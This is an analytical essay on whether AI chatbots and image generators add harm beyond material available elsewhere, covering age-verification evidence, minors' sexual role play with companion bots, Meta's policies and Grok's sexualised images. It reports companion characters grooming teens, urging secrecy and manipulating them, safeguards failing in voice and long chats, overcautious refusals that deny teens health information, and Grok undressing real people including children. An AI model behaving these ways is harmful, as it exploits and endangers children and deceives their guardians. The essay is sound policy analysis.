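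*Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* compared Google searches in states that had passed age-verification laws with a weighted blend of searches in other states. After three months, searches for the main site that complied had fallen by 51%. Searches for the main site that did not comply had risen by 48.1%, and searches for VPNs, which make a visitor appear to be in another state or country, had risen by 23.6%. These percentages have different starting points, so the rise does not cancel the fall. The paper concluded that people probably watched less overall, though search data cannot show how much less.

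Brown and colleagues used browsing records from a panel of about 550,000 American internet users to work out what happened to the time people had been spending on the 25 most popular sites. The records give each device's home location, so visits through a VPN still count towards the right state.

| What happened to the time | Minutes per device per week | Share of all time | Share of time on sites that restricted access |
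|---|---|---|---|
| It was already on sites that never restricted access | 2.29 | 49% | – |
| It stayed on restricted sites, probably through VPNs | 1.41 | 30% | 59% |
| It moved to unrestricted sites | 0.49 | 10% | 21% |
| It stopped | 0.49 | 10% | 21% |

About four fifths of the time spent on sites that restricted access continued in some form, which puts s at roughly 0.8. This estimate leaves out the half of all time that was spent on sites that stayed open, because it doesn't show how people respond to a barrier. Including it would raise s to 0.9, since only a tenth of the total time disappeared.

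That estimate is high, and it is the best evidence for the availability argument's third premise, that people would get the material elsewhere. But Brown and colleagues followed adults who already watched pornography, for about two months after the block, so the estimate measures how well an existing habit survives. A child who has never watched pornography has no such habit. XNXX is also a much closer substitute for Pornhub than either is for a chatbot that plays a character. Even for adults, the estimate may be a little high, because some of the remaining time on Pornhub came from people who saw only the notice announcing the block, although Brown and colleagues think there were few of them.

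The company that supplied the data does not track devices owned by minors, so Brown and colleagues looked for indirect evidence. Adults aged 18 to 24 cut back less than those aged 25 to 44, apparently because they used VPNs more, and teenagers may behave like the younger group. But on desktop computers, viewing fell further in households with children than in those without, as one would expect if some of the viewers were children who gave up. Brown and colleagues call the evidence on minors inconclusive.

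### What happened in the UK

The UK's main age-check rules took effect on 25 July 2025. Ofcom's count of VPN users, reported in *UK porn traffic down since beginning of age checks*, rose from 650,000 to a peak of more than 1.4 million in mid-August, then fell to 900,000. Pornhub's monthly visitors dropped to 7.2 million, 36% below August 2024. Visits to pornography sites overall fell by a third, according to MLex's *UK visits to porn sites fall by a third* (2025).

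Some of those visitors went to sites that ignored the rules. Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) tracked 58 sites and found that traffic fell sharply at those that had introduced checks. Of 17 sites without checks, ten gained visitors, and one went from nearly 10,000 a day to about 25,000. Ofcom concluded that age checks work at individual sites but not yet across the sector.

None of these figures distinguish minors from adults, because traffic data count devices and visits without recording anyone's age. Suppose five in every 100 visitors to a site are under 18, and the site loses 33 visitors when it starts checking ages. Those 33 might include all five minors or none, since many adults would rather leave than show their face or a passport. The surge in VPN use is just as hard to interpret, but it may have been mostly among adults. The Independent cites a survey by the charity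 Childnet in which 24% of young people had started using a VPN in the previous three months, compared with 21% a year earlier.

The closest thing to direct evidence on minors comes from five children who took part in both rounds of Ofcom's device tracking, before and after Pornhub introduced age checks. Their visits to Pornhub fell from 122 to eight, but four of the five visited more pornography sites than before. For one 14-year-old boy, other sites almost completely replaced Pornhub. In the first round he spent 26 minutes on Pornhub and used no other pornography site. In the second he visited 25 sites over the four weeks, for an hour in total, including 25 minutes on one with no age check.

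It would be a mistake to generalise from these five children, because Ofcom singled them out for having visited pornography sites in both rounds, which excluded any child who gave up after the checks arrived. The full sample suggests that some did give up, since half of the children who opened a pornography site opened only sites with age checks. Some of them may have got past a check or gone to X, and others may have clicked by mistake. But if a fair number wanted pornography and stopped at the age check, s for children of this age is well below the 0.8 found for adults.

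So s depends mostly on the child. It is probably as high for a teenager determined to find pornography as it is for adults, perhaps higher, and it is zero for a child who was not looking. Nobody has measured it for the curious child in between, who might try once and lose interest, or for any child whom a chatbot refused.

### The objection in court

Pornography companies used a version of the availability argument against the Texas age-verification law. They argued that the law is poorly fitted to its purpose if children can find the same material through a search engine or a social network. The law covers websites where more than a third of the content is sexual material obscene for minors. It exempts search engines, and most social networks fall below the threshold. In Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*, the companies' lawyer tells the Supreme Court that the trial judge found the age checks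 "wildly under-inclusive".

The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law 6–3 in *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025). The majority answered that a state "need not address all aspects of a problem in one fell swoop". It also thought Texas had sensible reasons for where it drew the line, since a site with a higher proportion of sexual content is less suitable for children, and a search engine has less control over the sites it links to.

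The majority applied a counterfactual test, asking whether the state's aim of protecting children "would be achieved less effectively absent the regulation". In the formula's terms, Texas needed the law to prevent only some harm, however little, so it could win even if most children went elsewhere. If minors responded as adults did in Brown and colleagues' data, their viewing would fall by 10%, which would be enough. But the majority did not estimate the size of the effect, and its ruling on what a state may do is not evidence that children in Texas now see less pornography.

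Justice Kagan (2025), writing for the three dissenters, agreed that such material can do children great harm. But while the majority compared the law with having no law, she wanted to compare it with other ways of protecting children, such as content filters. She would have upheld the law only if no alternative would protect children as well while burdening adults less, and she thought Texas might well pass that test.

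### If chatbots stay open while other routes close

Lawmakers wrote most of these rules for sites with a library of material. As Tech Policy Press' *When Age Assurance Laws Meet Chatbots* (2025) points out, a rule that applies when a third of a site's content is pornographic makes no sense for a chatbot, which has no stock of content until someone talks to it. The British law has a different gap, because its definition of pornographic content excludes anything that consists only of text and so does not cover written sexual conversations, however explicit.

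If websites start blocking minors and chatbots do not, a chatbot adds more harm even if it hasn't changed. Suppose minors have 1,000 sexual conversations with a chatbot, and each does one unit of harm, the same as a visit to a sexual website. If 800 of those conversations replace website visits, the chatbot adds 200 units of harm. If age checks on websites reduce the 800 to 500, it adds 500. The number of conversations may also rise, as minors who cannot get into a website try a chatbot. The availability argument therefore weakens as other services block minors, and a company that made it in good faith in 2024 would have to check whether it still holds.

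By the summer of 2026, sexual material had become harder for minors in the UK to find by other routes, but it was still available. When Ofcom tested general searches for pornography in May, a third of the first-page results on Google led to sites with neither an age check nor a block on British visitors. The test imitated a user who was not logged in, and Google applies stricter settings to users it takes to be children. The number of age-checked sites among the 100 most popular had been falling since January. But the government plans to keep under-16s off some social networks from spring 2027, which could reduce accidental exposure, a large part of the total.

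Some chatbot companies are limiting minors' access to sexual material through their own products. OpenAI now estimates users' ages and puts suspected minors in a more restricted version of ChatGPT, and Meta bars teenagers from its AI characters unless a parent approves. Many smaller companies sell chatbots made for sexual conversation, and they can still say that a child they turned away would go somewhere else.

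Any other open service could make the same argument. The children in Ofcom's study visited 121 pornography sites without age checks. Each site's owner could argue, perhaps correctly, that closing it would achieve nothing while the other 120 stayed open. Together, though, those sites are why children can get around age checks elsewhere. A high s is relevant to a single company's decision, but for a regulator who can act against many services at once, it is partly a result of the services not yet regulated.

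### The case against closing routes

Even if s is low, closing a route may do more harm than good. Most people who face an age check are adults with a legal right to the material behind it. Kagan pointed out that they must give information about their viewing habits to a website that might sell it or lose it to hackers, and that some will stay away as a result. The digital rights group EFF makes the same objection. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), from the think tank ITIF, adds that not every adult has government identification.

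*Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026) warns that once people use VPNs to avoid age checks, lawmakers will want to ban VPNs, which many employees need to connect to their office. The Children's Commissioner for England has already asked the government to explore ways of stopping children from using VPNs to avoid the checks. A researcher at the Phoenix Center, another think tank, argues that because minors are especially good with VPNs, the American laws may hinder adults more than children. The British evidence only partly supports this. A quarter of children aged 11 to 17 told Ofcom that they had used a VPN in the previous six months, but the most common reasons young people gave in the Childnet survey were online safety and privacy.

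Children who get round a barrier may end up somewhere worse. Tech Policy Press warns that restrictions on chatbots may push some minors to foreign services that regulators cannot reach, or to models that run on their own computers and may have fewer safeguards. By the formula, if s is 0.8, refusing a request does more harm than good when the alternative is more than 1.25 times as harmful as the chatbot, which is easy to imagine. If s is 0.5, the alternative has to be more than twice as harmful. Researchers have shown that people move to unregulated sites, but not that minors find worse material there than they would have seen before. The Commissioner's respondents were already seeing strangulation when no site had to check their age.

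Restrictions may also block information that children need. ITIF argues that if the law gives companies a vague duty to prevent harm, they will protect themselves by making it harder for minors to read about sexuality, eating disorders or mental health. This prediction is plausible, because a company risks a lawsuit if it tells a fifteen-year-old too much but risks very little if it doesn't answer. Such caution could also increase the demand for pornography. Another 17-year-old in the Commissioner's focus group said that some children look for it to find out what sex looks like. A chatbot that answered such a child's questions about sex and consent frankly, without trying to arouse, might make that search unnecessary, while one that refused to discuss sex at all could send the child to a pornography site.

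## How a sexual conversation with a chatbot differs from a web page

Some children who have a sexual conversation with a chatbot would have found sexual material that evening anyway. For them, the availability argument depends on its fourth premise, that material from another source would have done the same harm (hA = hB). One way to test this is to compare an explicit story that a chatbot makes up with the child to the same story read on a web page. Another is to compare the conversation with what the child would really have found, which would often have been a video. The conversation might be more harmful than the same words on a page but less harmful than the video. Only the second comparison shows whether the chatbot added harm, but the first shows which features of a conversation are harmful, and a developer can change those.

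### Adults posing as children

Much of the public evidence on how companion chatbots treat minors comes from adults posing as children. In 2025, two American campaign groups, ParentsTogether Action and Heat Initiative, ran such a test on Character.AI, a platform then open to anyone aged 13 or over, where users create characters for others to talk to. For ParentsTogether Action's report *Darling, Please Come Back Soon*, researchers posed as five invented children aged 12 to 15 and talked to 50 characters for about 50 hours in total. They registered the accounts to minors and also stated the child's age within the first five minutes of each opening conversation. They logged 669 harmful responses, about one every four and a half minutes.

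| Type of harm | Responses | What it included |
|---|---|---|
| Grooming and sexual exploitation | 296 | Adult characters flirting with the child or acting out sexual scenes |
| Emotional manipulation and addiction | 173 | Claiming to be human, or to feel abandoned when the child was away |
| Violence, harm to self and harm to others | 98 | Threatening adults who tried to separate the child from the character |
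| Mental health risks | 58 | Telling a child to stop taking prescribed medication |
| Racism and hate speech | 44 | Sympathising with racist or misogynist ideas |

These results are alarming, and they show that the platform's safeguards for teenagers often failed. They are weaker evidence of how often a real child would have met such responses. The researchers counted every harmful response separately, so one long sexual scene could add dozens to the total. They also gave each of the 50 characters a 15-minute trial and dropped those whose replies were perfunctory or repetitive, which left 26 for longer conversations. The trials took 12.5 hours, so about three quarters of the 50 hours went to the livelier characters. Real children probably prefer lively characters too, but the rate of harmful responses does not describe the platform as a whole. The totals also combine conversations in which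 the researchers deliberately raised sensitive topics with those in which the character raised them.

Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2025) describes a test of Character.AI that April. The nonprofit, which studies how media affect children, worked with specialists from Stanford's Brainstorm Lab for Mental Health Innovation. Character.AI refused many of the sexual prompts that testers sent from teenagers' accounts, but the testers could still get sexual replies. When some of them switched from typing to speaking, the safeguards seemed to disappear. In one voice conversation, a character went along with a sexual scene even though the tester had said that the user was 14. In another test, a tester posing as a 17-year-old girl proposed the sexual premise. This is a fair test of whether a character will refuse, but it doesn't show how often characters and teenagers end up in such scenes.

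Neither test compared the chatbot with anything else. The campaigners could have posed as the same five invented children on a search engine and a social network for ten hours each, and counted what they came across. The tests also couldn't measure harm to a child, since no children took part. An adult looking for bad behaviour may keep going when a twelve-year-old would have become bored or frightened and closed the app.

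### What children type

*How US Youth Use AI Chatbots* (Maheux, Boeldt and colleagues, 2026) partly fills that gap with data from real children. It analysed what 3,363 young Americans, whose parents had installed monitoring software on their phones or tablets, typed into AI apps between January and September 2025. Of these, 544 (16%) had engaged in sexual role play. A similar number, 527, had used an AI as a tool for something sexual, such as generating an image or asking what a condom is.

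By the study's totals, children who used AI as a tool for something sexual did so on an average of 2.6 days, while those who took part in sexual role play did so on nearly 12 (a day on which a child used two apps counts twice). A few heavy users may account for much of this difference. Still, it suggests that a chatbot often shouldn't be compared with a single visit to a web page. Many of the visits to pornography sites that Ofcom recorded lasted only seconds, whereas sexual role play was among the uses of AI for which children typed the most words.

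Sexual and romantic role play was also relatively more common among younger children. It occurred on 11–19% of the days on which children under 12 used an AI app, compared with 2–8% at ages 16 and 17, partly because older teenagers used AI more for tasks such as homework. Maheux and colleagues think their figures may be too low for American children in general, because children whose parents pay for monitoring are probably better supervised than most. The figures could also be too high, since some parents buy monitoring software because they are already worried. The software recorded only the child's side of the conversation, so the study cannot show who made it sexual. The study also did not measure effects on the children.

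### Meta's written rules

In August 2025 Reuters revealed that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had explicitly allowed its chatbots to have some sexual conversations with minors, so not all such conversations were safeguard failures. *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, Global News' version of the story, describes an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages on what the chatbots could acceptably say. The document permitted them to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". A chatbot could praise a young child's body in affectionate terms, but could not describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the document.

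Meta confirmed that the document was real. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the passages on children were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and that Meta had removed them after Reuters asked about them. He added that Meta prohibited sexual role play between adults and minors but had enforced the ban inconsistently. The *Letter to Meta on AI Chatbots* from Senator Markey's office objected that Meta had used the guidelines internally and changed them only after Reuters exposed them.

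The document defined what was acceptable, with the caveat that this was not always "ideal or even preferable", so it does not show how often Meta's chatbots behaved this way. Evelyn Douek, who studies the regulation of online speech at Stanford, told Reuters that a platform that lets a user post troubling content is in a different position from one that produces it. A search engine that leads a child to a pornography site did not write the site's content, whereas Meta's own system would have written the romantic reply to the child, under rules that Meta's staff had approved.

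### What a conversation adds

Unlike a web page, a chatbot answers the child personally. In Education Week (2025), Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media responded to the claim that dangerous information is available elsewhere by saying that a chatbot can present it in an encouraging tone. Cheng and colleagues' experiments on flattery showed that tone can matter, but the conversations they studied were about adults' everyday quarrels. Maheux and colleagues cite research on video games suggesting that taking part in violence predicts aggressive thoughts and behaviour better than watching it does, but they say it is unknown whether the interactivity of chatbots has a similar effect. It is therefore plausible but unproven that personal replies add to the harm of sexual conversations.

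Many companion chatbots also keep details from earlier conversations. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) examines 3,930 Reddit posts about AI companions that a language model had classified as likely written by teenagers. Some users described their conversations as a shared history with the character, and one sometimes could not tell whether a remembered event had happened in a chat or in ordinary life. If a sexual scene stays with a child in that way, it may do more harm than a page the child forgets. But these are individual accounts, and the researchers had searched for posts about attachment and distress, so the study cannot show how common such experiences are.

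Escalation is the feature that most invites comparison with grooming, in which an adult wins a child's trust in order to abuse them. Groomers often begin by befriending the child. For *StagePilot* (2026), researchers simulated grooming conversations by computer and asked online safety specialists to assess them. The specialists recognised the early friendship-building from real cases but found that the simulations often moved to later stages too quickly. Some of Character.AI's characters also became harmful within minutes, so the comparison probably fits better when a child returns to the same character for weeks.

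Safeguards may weaken during a long relationship of that kind. Torney says the longer a chat lasts, the harder it is for the company to enforce its limits. When the Consumer Federation of America (2026) tested chatbot characters on mental health, two eventually supported a user's wish to come off antidepressants and drew up a plan for doing so. This is evidence that a chatbot can become less safe as a conversation goes on, but it doesn't show that a gradual approach by a chatbot hurts a child more than sudden exposure to a video does.

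Characters on companion apps often claim to miss the user, which a web page cannot do. One user in Namvarpour and colleagues' study felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot, even though the user knew it was not real. Another used a chatbot almost every day, which cut into sleep, schoolwork and time with people. *AI as a Therapist, Companion, and Romantic Partner* suggests that intimacy strengthens such attachments, since a romantic chatbot can be constantly affirming and has no competing needs. The same review describes research on romantic chatbots as being at an early stage and based on observation rather than randomised trials.

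*Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* cites a large study that followed people over time and found that depression and anxiety predicted later dependence on AI. If a survey finds more depression among heavy chatbot users, this may therefore be because depressed people use chatbots more, rather than because chatbots make people depressed. The evidence that affection causes guilt and dependence in some teenagers is better than the evidence on memory or interactivity, because the teenagers themselves report the connection. The idea that affection makes sexual content more harmful is still a guess.

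A chatbot can also play a particular person. In ParentsTogether Action's test, all the grooming conversations involved adult characters, including a 34-year-old teacher. A child who rehearses a relationship with such a character may find a real one easier to accept, though no study appears to have tested this. Some evidence suggests that companion chatbots are poor at discouraging harmful plans. *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents* put six harmful proposals from fictional teenagers to ten chatbots. One proposal was to date an older teacher, according to the review *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*. The two companion chatbots endorsed 7 of 12 proposals, and the eight therapy chatbots endorsed 12 of 48. Two companion chatbots are too few for the exact rates to mean much, but the difference suggests that the role a developer gives the AI matters a lot.

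The clearest difference from a web page is that a chatbot can ask a child to keep a secret. In ParentsTogether Action's test, several characters told the child to hide a sexual or romantic relationship from their parents, and some threatened violence. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, quotes a Character.AI therapist character promising a tester, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." Sometimes the secrecy is only part of a story, as in a conversation in *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (2025), a romantic scene with the children's novel hero Percy Jackson in which the couple have something to hide. That is less worrying than an instruction to the child, though a young child may not see the difference.

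Secrecy matters because a parent who knows that something has upset a child can help. But many children keep quiet without a chatbot's encouragement. Click2Houston's *Nearly 1 in 5 US teens and young adults* (2026) reports a national survey in which 19.2% of people aged 12 to 21 had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, and nearly two thirds of those had told nobody. Many children also hide pornography from their parents. To show that a chatbot's request for secrecy does harm, a study would have to find that children who receive one are less likely to get help than children who were going to keep quiet anyway.

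Teenagers' reports suggest that pressure from chatbots is common. Florida Atlantic University's *60% of U.S. Teens Have Tried AI Chatbots, 11.4% Use Them Daily* describes a survey of 3,466 Americans aged 13 to 17. About 23% said that a chatbot had manipulated or pressured them, and nearly a third said that one had asked for personal information in a way that made them uncomfortable. Thirteen-year-olds reported several of these experiences at higher rates than older teenagers. The survey measured how teenagers felt about what happened, and a request for personal information could be anything from a sexual question to a routine one about where the user lives.

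### Why a chatbot may do less harm than what it replaces

Every feature described so far could make hA larger, but there are also good reasons to think it may be smaller than hB. A written role play needs no performers, so nobody is exploited in making it. There is also no predator. A person who grooms a child usually wants something beyond the conversation, such as a meeting or photographs, which they may later use for blackmail. A chatbot character cannot meet the child in person. The child can also close the app or, on some platforms, rewrite the character's last message, as some users in Namvarpour and colleagues' study did when a scene became unwelcome.

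The chatbot's material may also be milder than what is on the web. A written story in which two characters kiss seems tame beside the pornography showing strangulation that many respondents to the Children's Commissioner's survey had seen before they turned 18. But written role play can also be violent and sexually explicit, even when a child is writing half of it. Maheux and colleagues report that such role play was common in the messages they read.

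How much these points matter depends on what the chatbot replaces. Suppose that 100 children have a sexual conversation with a chatbot. Without it, 50 would have done nothing sexual, 40 would have watched pornography and ten would have had a sexual chat with an adult stranger. If watching pornography does one unit of harm and a chat with a stranger does ten, the children would have suffered 140 units in total without the chatbot. The chatbot therefore reduces harm if a conversation with it does less than 1.4 units on average. If the ten would have watched pornography instead of talking to a stranger, the total falls to 50 units, and a conversation has to do less than half a unit on average for the chatbot to reduce harm.

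These numbers are invented, but they show that a small group can determine the result. The best argument for the chatbot is that it keeps a few children away from strangers who would do them serious harm. Nobody seems to have measured whether it does. Children who get used to such conversations may also become more willing to have them with strangers, a harm the example leaves out.

Some teenagers also ask chatbots questions they will not ask anyone else. Thorn, a nonprofit that works on child safety online, surveyed more than 1,000 young people aged 9 to 17 in 2025. According to Education Week's *Artificial Intelligence Data* (2026), 29% of them had asked a chatbot for guidance on a sensitive or intimate topic. Thorn's *As AI Becomes Part of Kids’ Response to Online Harm* adds that 15% of those who had experienced an online sexual interaction confided in a chatbot or asked one for guidance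 afterwards, and a calm answer may have been the first help some of them got.

Namvarpour and colleagues describe one user who found it less awkward to try out different pronouns with a chatbot than with a person, and another who practised romantic conversations before confessing to a crush. *Artificial intelligence and immersive technologies for LGBTQ+ youth* concludes that chatbots may be especially valuable to LGBTQ+ teenagers, though most of the studies are small and few compare chatbots with established forms of help.

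These benefits are a good reason to let teenagers talk to chatbots about sex and relationships. They are a weaker reason to let chatbots take part in sexual scenes with them, because a chatbot can answer a question about consent without playing the user's lover. Common Sense Media similarly suggests, in its assessment of Character.AI, that a standard AI assistant may be a less risky source of non-judgemental support than a companion. Some of the young Reddit users also accepted limits on sexual material but objected to bans that took away comfort and creative writing as well.

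### How the rules for under-18s have changed

Since those tests, Character.AI and Meta have placed much tighter restrictions on minors. Character.AI stopped minors from having open-ended chats in November 2025, according to Robb's *AI Companions Presentation*. Until then, the company had mostly tried to make the chats safer, with filters for teenagers and weekly activity reports for parents. It had also relied on users to give their real age, so the effect of the ban depends on how well the company can recognise children who lie about theirs.

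Meta first retrained its chatbots and then restricted access. eWeek's *Meta Rolls Out New AI Parental Controls Amid Rising Concerns* reports that after the Reuters story, Meta blocked romantic and sexual dialogue with teenagers and limited teenagers to characters about subjects such as education, sports and hobbies. In October 2025, Mosseri and Wang (2025) announced in *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* controls that would let parents switch off one-to-one chats with AI characters. Three months later, Meta paused teenagers' access to the characters worldwide while it developed a version for them, as Diallo (2026) reported in *Meta Pauses Teen Access to AI Characters*. Teenagers can still use Meta's general assistant. In October 2026, Meta extended parental supervision to the assistant's own app. Parents can see the topics of their children's chats there but not the conversations, according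 to Hutchinson (2026) in *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app*.

The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *Supplementary Report* (2026) counts around 100 chatbot bills in American state legislatures in 2026, 16 of which became law.

A conversation with a chatbot also differs from a web page in the record it leaves. Reading a page adds a line to a child's browsing history, but talking to a chatbot creates a written record of what the child said about themselves, which a company can treat as an asset. Early in 2026, Character.AI settled several lawsuits that accused it of pushing teenagers towards self-harm and suicide, and on 12 October it filed for bankruptcy protection. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Dupré, 2026) reports that, according to state attorneys general, the platform's data included the chats of 2.1 million accounts belonging to American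 minors. Forty-two attorneys general tried to block the sale that followed the bankruptcy filing.

Character.AI announced the auction's outcome on 2 December in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The winning bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, offered more than $32 million and plans to keep the platform running. It will receive adult users' accounts and chat histories, but no accounts or data of users under 18. Character.AI did not say whether it would delete the under-18 accounts and data. The court still has to approve the sale. Hearings are scheduled for 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to complete the sale at the end of the month.

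The tests with invented children therefore describe a service that Character.AI no longer officially offers to minors. They are still useful evidence of what a popular companion app did when teenagers could use it, and of what smaller companies' apps might do now, but they are poor evidence of what a teenager would encounter on Character.AI or Instagram today.

### Evidence that could settle the comparison

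No ethics committee would let researchers randomly assign children to sexual conversations. Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for under-18s offers a partial substitute for such an experiment, because 17-year-olds lost access while 18-year-olds, who are otherwise very similar, kept it. Researchers could compare how wellbeing changed after November 2025 among regular users just under and just over 18. They would need to know which users had taken part in sexual role play, because the ban also ended harmless and helpful conversations.

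To interpret the result, researchers would have to measure how many users went elsewhere as well as how they felt. Suppose that the 17-year-olds who lost sexual role play fared no better and no worse afterwards, and that other sexual material replaced four in five of their conversations. By the formula, no change means that hA equals s × hB, so with s at 0.8 each conversation had done 80% as much harm as the material that replaced it. If the 17-year-olds fared better after the ban, hA would be more than 80% of hB, but the conversations would be more harmful than the other material only if the improvement were large enough to put hA above hB.

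Experiments could test the features of a conversation separately. Adult volunteers could read an explicit story or create a very similar one with a chatbot, and researchers could then add memory or expressions of affection one at a time. If the volunteers who talked to the chatbot were more distressed, or more inclined to excuse a character who ignored a refusal, that would be evidence that interaction makes the same content worse. The results might not apply to 13-year-olds. Requests for secrecy would be easier to study in teenagers, because the secret could be harmless, such as a surprise for a friend. Researchers could see whether teenagers whose chatbot had asked for secrecy were less likely to mention the conversation to a parent.

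To compare a chatbot with what children find elsewhere, researchers would have to follow children over time and record both sides of their chatbot conversations, along with the other sexual material they see. Maheux and colleagues call for studies that pair records of AI use with measures of wellbeing. Researchers would also have to compare children who were equally depressed and anxious at the start. If those who had sexual conversations with chatbots later showed more distress than those who watched pornography, or were more likely to accept an approach from an adult, hA would probably be above hB. If they showed less distress and had fewer sexual contacts with strangers, hA would probably be below hB.

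## Harassment and sexual images made by people using AI

Like the attacker in a weapons test, someone who sets out to humiliate a classmate with a fake nude picture means to do harm, has a victim in mind, and uses the AI as a tool. We can therefore ask how much the AI adds to the tools that person already had, and for this kind of abuse it often adds a great deal.

### What a harasser gains

Photo editing already existed, which is the usual availability argument here, but a new tool can still help a harasser in at least five ways.

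| What changes | With photo-editing software | With an AI that undresses people in photos |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Considerable practice | Uploading a photo |
| Cost | Software, or a fee to someone with the skill | Nothing, or a small fee |
| Time | Hours for a convincing picture | A minute or so |
| Number of victims | Few, because each one takes work | As many as there are photos |
| People willing to try | Those prepared to make the effort | Also those acting on a whim or a dare |

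With photo editing, a skilled editor could already make such a picture, so the AI gave that person no new ability, although it did give one to everybody else. This comparison covers only skill, not how long the picture takes, what it costs, how many victims one person can target or how many people try. An uplift trial assigns everyone the task, so it could show that people make better pictures with AI, but not that ten times as many people would make one.

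Suppose that 100,000 people have at some point wanted to humiliate someone they know in this way. The numbers are invented.

| | Photo editing | AI |
|---|---|---|
| People with the motive | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Able to make a convincing picture | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Go through with it | 20 (2% of those able) | 4,000 (4% of those able) |
| Victims of each | 1 | 3 |
| Victims in total | 20 | 12,000 |

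With the AI, 100 times as many people can make these images. The share who do so doubles, and each of them picks three victims instead of one, so there are 600 times as many victims (100 × 2 × 3). Only 20 of the 12,000 cases would have happened without the AI, so the substitution share, s, is about 0.002. Even if each AI image did only a hundredth of the harm of a hand-made one, the total harm would be six times as high.

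A company that runs one such service could use similar services as its baseline instead. If nine in ten of its users would otherwise have gone to a rival, the company adds 1,200 victims instead of nearly 12,000. This version of the availability argument is much better than the one about photo editing, but it depends on how many users would switch.

### From Photoshop to nudification sites

Kapoor and colleagues applied their six-step framework to intimate images in early 2024. They acknowledged that the problem was older than open image models. People had long used Photoshop to make such images, and by 2020 users of a bot on the messaging app Telegram had made more than 100,000 sexualised images of women with older techniques. Kapoor and colleagues still found that open image models pose a considerable marginal risk. Someone can train such a model further on photographs of a particular person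 and share the result, which lets people with no expertise make sexual pictures of that person. Developers cannot recall the models, and many run on an ordinary laptop or phone. But Kapoor and colleagues thought it feasible to crack down on the versions tailored to particular people and on the distribution of the pictures.

*Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) found almost 35,000 of the tailored versions, most on the model-sharing site Civitai, with just under 15 million downloads since late 2022. Of more than 2,000 that the researchers analysed in detail, 96% targeted women. The targets ranged from celebrities to Instagram users with few followers. Downloads don't measure how many images people made, because one person may download a model and never use it while another makes thousands of images with it. But the range of targets is what one would expect if making the images now took less skill,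 because people mostly targeted celebrities when the work was difficult. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of the message board 4chan, similarly contrasts older face-swapping tools, which required substantial expertise, with today's "remarkably low" barrier.

Many people now use a nudification site instead of the model. These sites make a fake nude of the person in any photo a user uploads. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) describes search engines that link users directly to such sites and to articles ranking the best ones. Mantzarlis (2025), in *AI Nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*, estimated that the business was worth up to $36 million a year. That figure is evidence against the argument about photo editing, because people probably wouldn't pay so much for something they could do just as well with ordinary software.

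### How many children are victims

In Thorn's 2025 survey of young people, one in 25 teenagers said they had been the victim of an AI deepfake nude (Thorn, *Young people are turning to AI after online harm*, 2026). Another 7% had seen one of another child, and 13% of teenagers were not sure whether they had.

UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, estimates in *‘Deepfake abuse is abuse’* (2026) that at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries had their images turned into sexually explicit deepfakes within a year. In some of those countries the rate was one child in 25. UNICEF and the polling company Ipsos surveyed about 1,000 internet users aged 12 to 17 in each country, using nationally representative samples of households, and scaled the results up to the population. The estimate omits children who do not know that a deepfake of them exists, and it may include some who wrongly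 think that one does.

These figures include children whom somebody would have humiliated with photo-editing software if AI had not been available. Subtracting them would show how much AI added. They are probably a small part of the total, because one in 25 is about one child in every classroom, and few classrooms contain somebody with the skill, time and wish to fake a nude picture by hand.

### Grok on X

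The largest known episode began on the social network X in late December 2025, when users discovered that Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, would edit photos of real people on request. A user could ask Grok's X account to take the clothes off a woman in a photo, and it would post the result publicly. Interest surged on 31 December, when Musk shared a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini, according to *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026).

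Two groups estimated the number of images. Conger and colleagues at the New York Times obtained posts from an analytics company and found that Grok had posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January. They ran 525,000 of these through two AI models, one to detect women and the other to detect sexual content, and checked some by hand. They conservatively estimated that 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

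The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning research group, took a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok made from 29 December to 8 January. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of them, or 65%, were sexualised, which implies about three million in total. This estimate is higher than the Times' partly because it includes men and children as well as women. The sample also contained 101 sexualised images of children, from which the Center estimated a total of more than 23,000. Because that number is so small, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Musk sued the Center in 2023 over its research on X, so it is not a neutral party, but the Times' figure is of the same order.

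Neither figure is the number of victims, because one woman may appear in many images and the Center counted swimwear as sexualised. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes that the Center did not look at the original photos or prompts, or determine whether anyone had consented. Some users may have edited pictures of themselves, as Musk did.

#### What Grok added

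In the nine days before Musk's posts, Grok had posted 311,762 images of all kinds. Even if all of them were sexualised, its output of sexualised images rose by about 1.5 million in the next nine days. Some of the people who asked for these images might otherwise have used a nudification site, but nobody has measured how many. Those sites were as easy to reach on 28 December as on 2 January. The difference was that people could now make the images for free in an app they already had open, while the platform's owner treated it as a joke. So s was probably low for most of these users. Each image may also have done more harm than one made on a nudification site, because Grok published its pictures on a large social network, where the woman's friends and colleagues might see them.

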